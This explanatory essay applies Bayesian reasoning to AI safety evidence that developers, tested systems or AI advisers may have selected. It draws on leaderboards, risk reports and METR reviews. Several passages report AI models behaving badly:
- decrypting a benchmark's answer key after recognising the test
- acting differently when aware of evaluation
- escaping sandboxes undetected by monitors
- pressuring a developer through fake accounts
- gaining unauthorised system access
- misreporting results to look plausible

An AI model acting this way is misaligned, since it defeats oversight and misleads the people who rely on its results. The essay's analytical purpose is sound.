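# Probability ranges or single verdicts: reporting AI safety conclusions when the evidence may have been selected

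## What selected evidence does to a conclusion

Regulators, outside evaluators, and developers' own safety staff have to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to use, or whether an answer it produced is right. They often judge from evidence that someone else gathered and chose to show them, such as a developer's test results, the facts an AI adviser cites when arguing for an answer, or the behaviour of a system that may act differently when it recognises a test.

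The *overseer* is the person or body that must judge whether some hypothesis is true, such as "this system is safe". The *reporter* chooses what the overseer sees and presents it in a report. The report can mislead even if every line is accurate, because the reporter may have left things out. Overseers usually state their conclusion as a *point verdict*, meaning one category ("low risk") or one probability. Whether they should do so when the evidence may be selected depends on how selection affects the strength of evidence, which we can work out with a little probability theory.

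### Bayes' rule

The *prior* is the overseer's confidence that the hypothesis is true before reading the report, written as a number between 0 and 1. The *posterior* is that confidence after reading. They are connected by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so it should not change the overseer's confidence.

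The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, and a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

*Bayes' rule*, a University of Dundee text for forensic scientists, explains that the rule leaves the prior, or starting probability, to personal judgement and removes judgement only from the step between prior and posterior. Two overseers with different priors can reach different posteriors, but they should agree on how far the evidence moved them.

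### Ten passes, two conclusions

Suppose a safe system passes each test of a certain kind with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.60. These figures are invented, but they reflect the fact that an unsafe system can behave well most of the time. Suppose also that test results are independent for a given system, and that the overseer's prior probability that the system is safe is 0.5. The reporter shows the overseer ten passes.

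If the reporter ran exactly ten tests and reports all of them, a safe system would produce this report with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. An unsafe system would produce it with probability 0.60^10, or about 0.006. The likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.60)^10, about 99. Even prior odds become odds of 99 to 1, and the posterior is 0.99. A more sceptical overseer with a prior of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9, would get to 11 to 1, or about 0.92. (The 0.006 is the chance that an unsafe system passes ten times running. It is not the chance that this system is unsafe, and lawyers know the confusion of the two as the prosecutor's fallacy.)

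Suppose instead that the reporter kept testing until it had ten passes and left out the failures. A safe system would need ten or eleven tests on average and an unsafe one about seventeen, but both would eventually produce ten passes. Even with a budget of only thirty tests, the reporter would collect ten passes from an unsafe system about 99.9 percent of the time. Because the report would be the same whether the system was safe or unsafe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at the prior of 0.5.

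| What the reporter did | Chance of this report if safe | Chance of this report if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran ten tests, reported all | 0.60 | 0.006 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Tested until it had ten passes, reported only those | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.5 |

The overseer holds the same sheet of paper in both rows, and nobody has lied.

Open-ended testing is harmless on its own. If the reporter tested until the tenth pass and then handed over the complete log, the overseer could multiply the odds that the system is safe by 1.58 for every pass and divide them by 8 for every failure (a failure has probability 0.05 from a safe system and 0.40 from an unsafe one). Ten passes and one failure would give a likelihood ratio of about 12. With two failures it would be about 1.5, and with three the log would be evidence against safety. An unsafe system would typically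 produce six or seven failures before the tenth pass, compared with none or one for a safe system. Because the log would always contain ten passes, only the failures could help the overseer distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one, and the reporter discarded them.

### The report is the evidence

The likelihood ratio that matters is therefore

(chance the reporter makes this report if the system is safe) ÷ (chance the reporter makes this report if the system is unsafe)

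How much a report supports a conclusion depends on how likely the reporter was to make it if the conclusion is true and how likely if it is false. The truth of the report's contents is only one factor in those probabilities. To work out either one, the overseer needs to know the *selection rule*, which is how the reporter decides what to show in each possible situation.

The principle is much older than AI testing. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) formalize the idea that hearing a statement can provide more information than the fact that it is true, as in the Monty Hall puzzle about a game-show host who opens a door. They add that people can make the mistake of ignoring this extra information whether they regard probabilities as personal degrees of belief or as long-run frequencies. Philosophers make a similar point with the "requirement of total evidence", which says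 that people should update on everything they know. That often includes how the evidence was collected, as Kotzen notes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, though philosophers disagree about how to apply the requirement.

*The Bottom Line*, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and a "clever arguer" who wants to persuade a buyer that the diamond is in box B. The arguer first writes that conclusion at the bottom of a sheet of paper. The arguer then lists above it the signs that favour box B (it has a blue stamp, it is lighter than box A) and leaves out those that favour box A. Once the conclusion is written, nothing the arguer adds above it can make it more likely to be right.

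*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a sequel on the website Read the Sequences, makes the case harder by supposing that the law forbids the arguer to say anything false. Boxes with diamonds bear blue stamps more often than empty ones, so a true statement that a box has a blue stamp looks like valid evidence. If there are enough such signs to choose from, a listener who updates on each statement in turn will reach whatever conclusion the arguer wants. The listener can avoid this by updating on the fact that the arguer, given their method of choosing what to say, mentioned the stamp.

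The same essay includes a version with coins, where the probabilities can be calculated. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands heads one time in three. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had picked those three flips in advance, the likelihood ratio for a heads-biased coin is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the posterior probability that the coin is heads-biased is 0.89. If the speaker's practice is to name every head, then the other seven flips were tails, the ratio is 1/16, and the posterior is 0.06. If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the posterior is about 0.59. The conclusion to draw from the same true statement therefore depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report, and if the speaker names every head, the statement is strong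 evidence that the coin favors tails, even though it mentions only heads.

An overseer still cannot dismiss whatever a motivated party says. The Read the Sequences essay warns against this because one could object that "that argument was filtered" to any unwelcome fact. Someone who already knows the other side's best points has no reason to imagine more hidden ones, so they can still treat the blue stamp as evidence. In the testing example, a reporter who searched for its ten passes leaves the overseer at 0.5, because the search makes the passes uninformative but does not suggest that the system is unsafe.

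Economists who study persuasion would call the overseer who answers 0.99 without asking about the rule "naive". Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, define the "naive belief" as the one a receiver would hold if the sender had disclosed every experiment. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a "selection-naive" receiver, which weighs each displayed item properly but draws no inference from which items were shown and which were withheld. Its answer would be right if the choice of items had nothing to do with the truth.

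This kind of naivety matters more when reporters mislead people mostly by withholding results than when they mostly invent data, which an audit might catch. Dai and colleagues note that in medicine, falsification is less common than hiding or delaying results and typically brings harsher penalties. They cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for only 40.9 percent of the trials.

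### Three kinds of uncertainty

An overseer who distrusts a single probability of 0.99 may ask for error bars. These can mean several things, and the ones usually reported with test results do not account for selection of the evidence.

With only ten tests, luck alone could make a system look better or worse than it is. This is *sampling error*, and the usual tool for it is a confidence interval. A 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would capture the true pass rate 95 percent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula most evaluators of language models use fails on small test sets. If a model passes all ten tests, the interval has zero width, as if ten passes had proved a pass rate of exactly 1. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, an older formula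 for proportions, or a Bayesian "credible interval", which has a 95 percent posterior probability of containing the true rate. For ten passes out of ten, both run from about 0.72 to 1.

That is an improvement, but it would not help here, because the formula treats the ten results as the complete set. It returns the same interval, 0.72 to 1, even if the reporter picked the ten passes from seventeen tests. That interval contains the safe system's 0.95 and excludes the unsafe system's 0.60, so it looks like support for safety either way. Wider intervals have the same problem. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for the second are wider because they allow for which questions were drawn, but they don't allow for a reporter who ran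 the benchmark five times and submitted only the best run.

More data of the same kind makes this worse. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with more care, was off by about 4 points. The error of a survey average is the product of three quantities:

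error = (correlation between a person's answer and that person's being in the data) × √((N − n)/n) × (spread of answers in the population)

where n is the number of people who responded and N is the size of the population. With 250,000 responses from roughly 250 million adults, the middle term is about 32, so a correlation of around 0.01 is enough to produce an error of that size. In April 2021 the survey was worth less than a random sample of ten people. Nobody had selected those respondents in order to deceive. In the testing example, where someone might have, a hundred passes reported in full would give a likelihood ratio of around 10^20, and a hundred passes from a reporter who tested until it had a hundred would still give 1.

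*Uncertainty about the hypothesis* is separate, and a probability expresses it. An overseer who knows exactly what the reporter did may still not know whether the system is safe. Their probability that it is safe is 0.99 if the reporter reported everything, and 0.5 if they know the reporter searched for passes. The 0.5 is a definite answer because it follows from the prior and a selection rule the overseer knows.

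An overseer may also not know the selection rule. Given ten reported passes, they can calculate a posterior for each row of the table, but they cannot calculate which row applies. The natural way to report this is as a range of probabilities, from 0.5 to 0.99 if those two rules are the only possibilities. Unlike a 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate, this range has no confidence level and concerns the safety of the system. More passes from the same reporter may not narrow it, but finding out how the reporter selects results would.

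Overseers are often in this position. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) attributes the loss of information to the receiver's inability to check whether the sender omitted data and how much data the sender had to begin with. In the model of Dai and colleagues, a receiver who knows the largest number of extra experiments the sender could have run has no problem, because the sender can run that many and disclose them all, which proves that nothing is missing. The sender loses credibility when the receiver does not know that number.

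People disagree about whether ignorance of this kind deserves its own notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the standard motivating example. One coin is known to be fair, and about half of a hundred tosses have come up heads. Another coin has an unknown bias and no recorded tosses. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 0.5 for both. If sets of probabilities are allowed, they can write {0.5} for the fair coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the other, so the answer shows the difference in evidence. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference already shows in how far each 0.5 would move after the next toss.

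An overseer who sees ten passed tests but doesn't know how they were selected could report one of three things. The first is a single probability that the system is safe, calculated by deciding how probable each possible selection rule is and averaging over the rules. The second is the range of probabilities across those rules, along with the rules that produce its two ends. The third is a more limited claim that puts no probability on safety, such as "the system passed these ten tests" or "if the developer reported every test, the results favour safety by 99 to 1".

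## How evidence about AI systems is selected, and how conclusions are stated now

The reporter can be a developer, the tested system itself or an AI adviser, and there are documented cases of selection by all three.

### Developers choose which results and documents to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, which journalists and companies follow closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a handful of companies enter many variants of a model privately and publish only the one that scored best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

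Choosing the highest-rated of several variants inflates ratings even if every vote is honest, because a rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a company enters several equally good variants, and the luck in each rating follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest of ten ratings will be 1.54σ too high, and the highest of 27 about 2σ too high. Singh and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten variants adds about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

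Some of that gain can be real, because variants differ in quality and the highest-scoring of ten may well be a better model. But someone who sees only the published rating can't tell how much of it is luck without knowing how many variants the company tried and how the others scored.

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began to investigate after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model to users less often than its rivals' models. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned of the private testing. The next month, the organisers published a policy committing them to consistent sampling. When the paper came out, the organisers replied that letting one company submit more models is not unfair to a company that submits fewer. That may settle the matter between the companies, but it doesn't help readers interpret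 the rating. Singh and colleagues' main remedy would help, because it would require the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

Developers also choose which documents outsiders may read, often for reasons unrelated to how safe the system looks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of autumn 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so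 readers know that evidence is missing. They can't tell how it would change their conclusions, and METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it.

Such a disclosure can also be reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no company's redactions removed information important to the conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can then exclude many possible selection rules.

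### Tested systems may recognise the test

When a developer leaves failures out of a report, an auditor could still find them in the developer's files. Other influences act earlier and change what happens during the test. Singh and colleagues found one in the same leaderboard. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Even someone with the complete record of that test would overestimate the model's general quality.

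The problem is harder when a system can detect that it is being tested, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. In March 2026, Anthropic described a case involving Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder, the model inferred that its question probably belonged to a benchmark and worked through a list of known ones, ruling out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then used sub-agents to find BrowseComp. The answers were encrypted, but the key was in publicly available source code, and the model wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool could not read the encrypted file, the model found another copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

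This was rare. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, lists 11 cases in which answers came from benchmark materials. Most involved ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that quote the questions, and only two runs followed the pattern above. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran the 11 problems again. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. How Anthropic found these cases matters more to an overseer than the size of the correction. A correct answer is scored the same whether the model researched it or decrypted it, so only the transcripts could show which it had done. Even with the transcripts, Anthropic's first detection method missed three further unintended solutions in a different configuration of the same test.

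Most test recognition is less visible. Researchers who examined a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning found signs that it recognised a test in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-repair tasks. The same signs appeared in under 1 percent of real conversations. Anthropic applied a stricter standard to Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, counting only the audit transcripts in which internal signs of test recognition were connected to a concrete choice by the model. As cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 percent of transcripts met that standard, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models.

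The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that outside oversight is getting harder for several related reasons. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, gives the main figures:

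- In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Written reasoning is one of the main places where evaluators look for signs of test recognition, so a model that needs less of it leaves less evidence.
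- In the weakest simulated sandbox (an environment meant to confine the model), 45 percent of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was under 15 percent.

The last figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape. If it attempted one in all the others, undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. A reporter could accurately report either percentage. The institute also tested a version of the model with safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

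The ten-pass example shows what test recognition can do to a conclusion. Suppose the reporter ran exactly ten tests and disclosed all of them, so that nothing is missing. Suppose also that an unsafe system passes with probability 0.60 when it does not recognise a test, but matches the safe system's 0.95 when it does. If it recognises a share *r* of tests, independently each time, then

unsafe system's pass rate = 0.95*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*)

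and the likelihood ratio for ten passes is 0.95 divided by this rate, to the tenth power.

| Share of tests recognised | Unsafe system's pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 26 percent | 0.69 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 96 percent | 0.94 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| All | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a system recognizes every test and avoids failing in it, a complete and honest log of the results is no better as evidence than a log from a reporter who discarded every failure. Auditing the developer's files would not help, because the failures never happened during testing. The selection rule then includes how the system decides to behave.

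The middle rows are based on real recognition rates, interpreted pessimistically. A model that considers whether something is a test has not necessarily recognised it as one, and a model that does recognise a test may not behave any differently. The size of the change in behaviour is missing, and cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about this for Mythos 5.2, in either direction.

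*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured this. It used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 and 53 percent. Fable 5.2 therefore behaved well in 66 percent of runs without the line and 93 percent with it, close to the invented 60 and 95 percent above. The experiment covered only one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

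A model that believes it is in a test may be more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Because believing it is in a test can change a model's behaviour in either direction, an overseer can't correct for that belief by always marking the results down.

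Experts with access to the models also sometimes disagree about how much of an improvement to credit to the models' recognition of the test. During one AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but as XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. One would expect better test results under either explanation.

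### AI advisers choose what people read

Most people can't read a million transcripts, or even every page of a long technical report, so they ask an AI model to find the passages that matter and explain what follows from them. They can then check that each quotation appears in the source, which catches invented quotations but not important passages the model left out.

If an unsafe system passed sixty tests out of a hundred, an AI adviser arguing that the system is safe can quote ten of the passes, and each quotation will match the log. The adviser can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If developers train it to produce answers that people find convincing, the training will favour whichever quotations convince them. One proposed response is to have two advisers argue against each other.

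Some of the clearest documented cases involve models reporting on their own work. In runs where Fable 5.2 had seemed honest, peralice found on closer inspection that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the METR report on the four companies, describes an agent that cheated on a task and then widened the confidence interval around its result so that it would "look plausible" to reviewers. The agent used a wider interval, which usually makes a result look more modest, to make a false result more believable.

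An AI agent searching for evidence can also miss some without any motive to hide it. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for its hacking incidents, and it disclosed three on July 30, 2026. The agent had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. How much an overseer should rely on that result depends on how reliably Claude flags serious misconduct in transcripts of Claude.

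### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but staff didn't know about it when the company rated the risk from misaligned models "very low" in a report that February. The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, covered models up to July 15 and raised the rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" to "low". This category concerns catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Anthropic published the single rating "low" while acknowledging that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low".

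The argument behind the rating consists of claims whose probabilities are stated in words. One central claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and that Anthropic does not know about. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, each of which supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of how the finished models behave.

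Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If three independent lines of evidence each favoured safety by 3 to 1, together they would favour it by 27 to 1, and an overseer who began with a 0.5 probability of safety would end at 0.96. If all three were the same evidence in different forms, the total would stay at 3 to 1 and the overseer would end at 0.75. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, could weaken the assessment of the finished models, and also the experience with earlier models to the extent that it came from similar assessments. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Readers cannot tell from the word "low" how much the rating would change if that were so.

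Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because safeguards or alignment training would stop them. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

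These judgements are compatible. If a method would probably return "low" even when the risk was higher, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and an overseer learns little from its rating. METR could still agree with the rating because it had another reason to believe the risk was low. But that reason is likely to stop holding as models become more capable, and an overseer who sees only that both organisations chose "low" would not know this.

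Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they did not change any conclusion during the company's review. The selection occurred in the Risk Report, whose public version omitted examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave them out, but on this point the public saw a more favourable picture than METR did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz qualified his favourable reading of the August report with the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst".

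METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. The first was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. For that review, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment.

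Two further reviews covered the risk that AI could automate research and speed it up beyond human control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the February risk rating of "very low" but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

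### What a category leaves out

METR repeatedly judged separately how large the risk probably was and how well the evidence established it. A risk category expresses only the first judgement, and only coarsely. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic rated one model's risk "very low, but higher than for" its predecessors. The risk had grown without reaching the next category, so a reader who compared only the categories would have seen no change.

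In the testing example, suppose an overseer trusts the reporter to disclose all ten tests but knows only that an unsafe system would recognise somewhere between none and 96 percent of them. The posterior that the system is safe then lies between 0.54 and 0.99. "Probably safe" is true at both ends. Readers could rely on that verdict if they needed only better-than-even odds but not if they needed 95 percent, and they could not tell from the verdict alone whether it met their threshold. A report of "0.54 to 0.99, depending on how often an unsafe system would recognise these tests" would let them check, and would identify the recognition rate as the next thing to investigate.

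Categories do have practical advantages. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" was easy to notice, and Axios could report it in a sentence. If the company had published two overlapping ranges, with the second slightly higher, fewer people might have understood that its estimate of the risk had risen. Reviewers can also put their reservations into words, as METR did.

The larger obstacle is that calculating a range for a real system requires figures that developers have mostly not published. The ends of the range above come from two assumed pass rates, one for an unsafe system that recognises the test and one for an unsafe system that does not. For Mythos 5.2, an overseer has a figure for how often recognising a test shaped some choice (43 percent of audit transcripts), but not for how much worse the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test.

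## The case for a single probability

An overseer who does not know the selection rule can assign a probability to each possible rule, as with any other unknown. In the diamond-box example from Read the Sequences, a listener unsure of the clever arguer's method can work out the chance of hearing about the blue stamp under each method, then average those chances, weighted by each method's plausibility. This gives one likelihood ratio and one posterior.

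### Mixing trust with suspicion

The economists Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give this idea an exact form. Their agent receives a signal along with an account of how it came about. The agent gives that account a weight τ (the Greek letter tau) between 0 and 1, which measures trust, and gives the remaining 1 − τ to an alternative account:

chance of the report = τ × (chance under the stated rule) + (1 − τ) × (chance under the alternative)

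The agent works this out once assuming the hypothesis is true and once assuming it is false, then applies Bayes' rule as usual.

In the testing example, the stated rule is "we ran ten tests and these are all the results". The alternative is an unlimited search, which always ends in ten passes. Noor and Yang use almost the same alternative in one of their examples, where a strategic sender shows the favourable signal whatever the truth is. If the stated rule was followed with probability τ = 0.9, a safe system leads to the report with probability 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, and an unsafe one with probability 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.105. The likelihood ratio is about 6, and the posterior probability that the system is safe is 0.86.

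| Trust before the report (τ) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior that the system is safe | Trust after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 38 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Even a 1 percent probability that the results were selected cuts the likelihood ratio from 99 to 38. Under full reporting, an unsafe system would pass all ten tests only 0.6 percent of the time, so if the system is unsafe, selection is a more likely explanation for the report than luck.

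The last column shows that the report also changes the overseer's opinion of the reporter. Averaged over safe and unsafe systems, full reporting would produce ten straight passes about 30 percent of the time, while unlimited selection would produce them every time. Ten straight passes therefore favour selection by more than 3 to 1, and the overseer's trust in the reporter falls from 0.9 to 0.73. The posterior of 0.86 is the average of 0.99 and 0.5, weighted by 0.73 and 0.27.

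This has some consequences that a reader who trusted the report completely would miss. If the reporter shows twenty passes instead of ten, the posterior at τ = 0.9 goes down, from 0.86 to 0.81. With a hundred passes it is 0.51. A safe system fails one test in twenty, so it would get through a hundred without a failure only about 0.6 percent of the time, and a record that clean is far more likely to come from someone who threw the failures away. Admitting a failure has the opposite effect. A complete log of ten passes and one failure could not have come from a reporter who discards every failure, so trust rises to 1 and the posterior is 0.93, higher than for ten clean passes. (A reporter who expected this reasoning would leave one failure in, and the overseer would then need a different alternative in the mixture.)

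Noor and Yang illustrate the same effect with a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. Suppose one sibling texts often and another almost never does, but a request from either, if genuine, is equally good evidence of real need. Someone who never thinks of scams would respond to both messages in the same way, while someone who does would be warier of the second, because a message the sibling was so unlikely to send is more likely to come from a scammer. They prove that an agent who departs from standard Bayesian updating only in this respect must behave as if mixing the stated account with a single alternative at a fixed weight. That alternative can be an average of many, so an overseer can consider any number of selection rules and still arrive at one probability.

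People who agree on τ can still end up trusting the reporter to different degrees. A sceptical overseer whose prior for safety is 0.1 finds ten passes more surprising under full reporting than an overseer whose prior is 0.5. Both use the likelihood ratio of 6.1, but the sceptic's trust in the reporter falls from 0.9 to 0.37, so the sceptic will discount the reporter's next report more heavily. Noor and Yang show that a form of confirmation bias can arise this way without anyone making a reasoning error.

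### Deducing the rule from the reporter's aims

So far τ is a matter of judgement. Game theorists have tried to do better by deducing the selection rule from what the reporter wants. Suppose everyone knows that the reporter wants the system to look as safe as possible and can prove any true claim at no cost. The classic result is that the reporter ends up disclosing everything, through a process economists call unravelling. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) traces this result to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

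Suppose a developer's safety score is equally likely to be 90, 70, 50 or 30, and the developer can either publish it or stay silent. If every developer stayed silent, the overseer would credit each with the average, 60. Developers with 90 or 70 would then do better to publish. Once they do, the developers still silent have scores of 50 or 30, which average 40, so a developer with 50 publishes too. Only a developer with 30 gains nothing by publishing, so the overseer can infer a score of 30 from silence.

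An overseer who reasons like this should assign a lower probability of safety after seeing the ten passes than the table suggests. If the reporter could easily have shown the full log and didn't, the overseer should assume it contains many failures. Three failures were enough for the log to count as evidence against safety, so the posterior would fall below 0.5.

But the reporter may have no log to show. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list this among the known obstacles to unravelling and credit it to Dye (1985). Suppose half of all developers are silent because they never ran the evaluation, and their scores would average 60. If developers who know that they have 50 or 30 also stay silent, the average score among silent developers is about 53, so a developer with 50 does better by not disclosing. Disclosure is incomplete, but the overseer can still assign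 a definite value to silence if they know how many developers have nothing to disclose.

Unravelling can also fail because the overseer's decision is too coarse. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that when the overseer can only approve or reject, a reporter with excellent results may not mind being mistaken for one with mediocre results if both would be approved. Shishkin and colleagues give an example with a seller whose product quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one version, the seller profits only from a premium bundle, which the buyer wants if expected quality is at least 0.75. Every seller above 0.5 can truthfully say "my quality is at least 0.5". Their average quality is exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle from all of them. Had she known which sellers were between 0.5 and 0.75, she would have bought only the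 basic product from them. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome of this game, as are many outcomes in between, and the buyer cannot work out which one they are in from the seller's aims.

Guessing wrong about why someone disclosed evidence can be worse than ignoring the evidence. Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, imagine a defendant with a surveillance video that places him 20 miles from a robbery, 40 minutes before it happened. At face value, the video slightly favours innocence. A jury that thinks innocent defendants are the ones who would show it will move further towards acquittal. But an innocent defendant will withhold the video if he expects the jury to read it as a sign of guilt, and a guilty one will show it if he expects the opposite. The jury then moves in the wrong direction, even though everyone is rational and uses Bayes'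 rule. Bull and Watson conclude that courts should sometimes exclude relevant evidence, which challenges the view that a careful Bayesian can always make use of one more fact.

In adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced in 2009, the analyst advises one side. The analyst writes down the opponent's decision problem, puts probability distributions on whatever they do not know about the opponent's aims and beliefs, and then calculates how likely the opponent is to choose each action. The method does not assume that the two sides have found an equilibrium.

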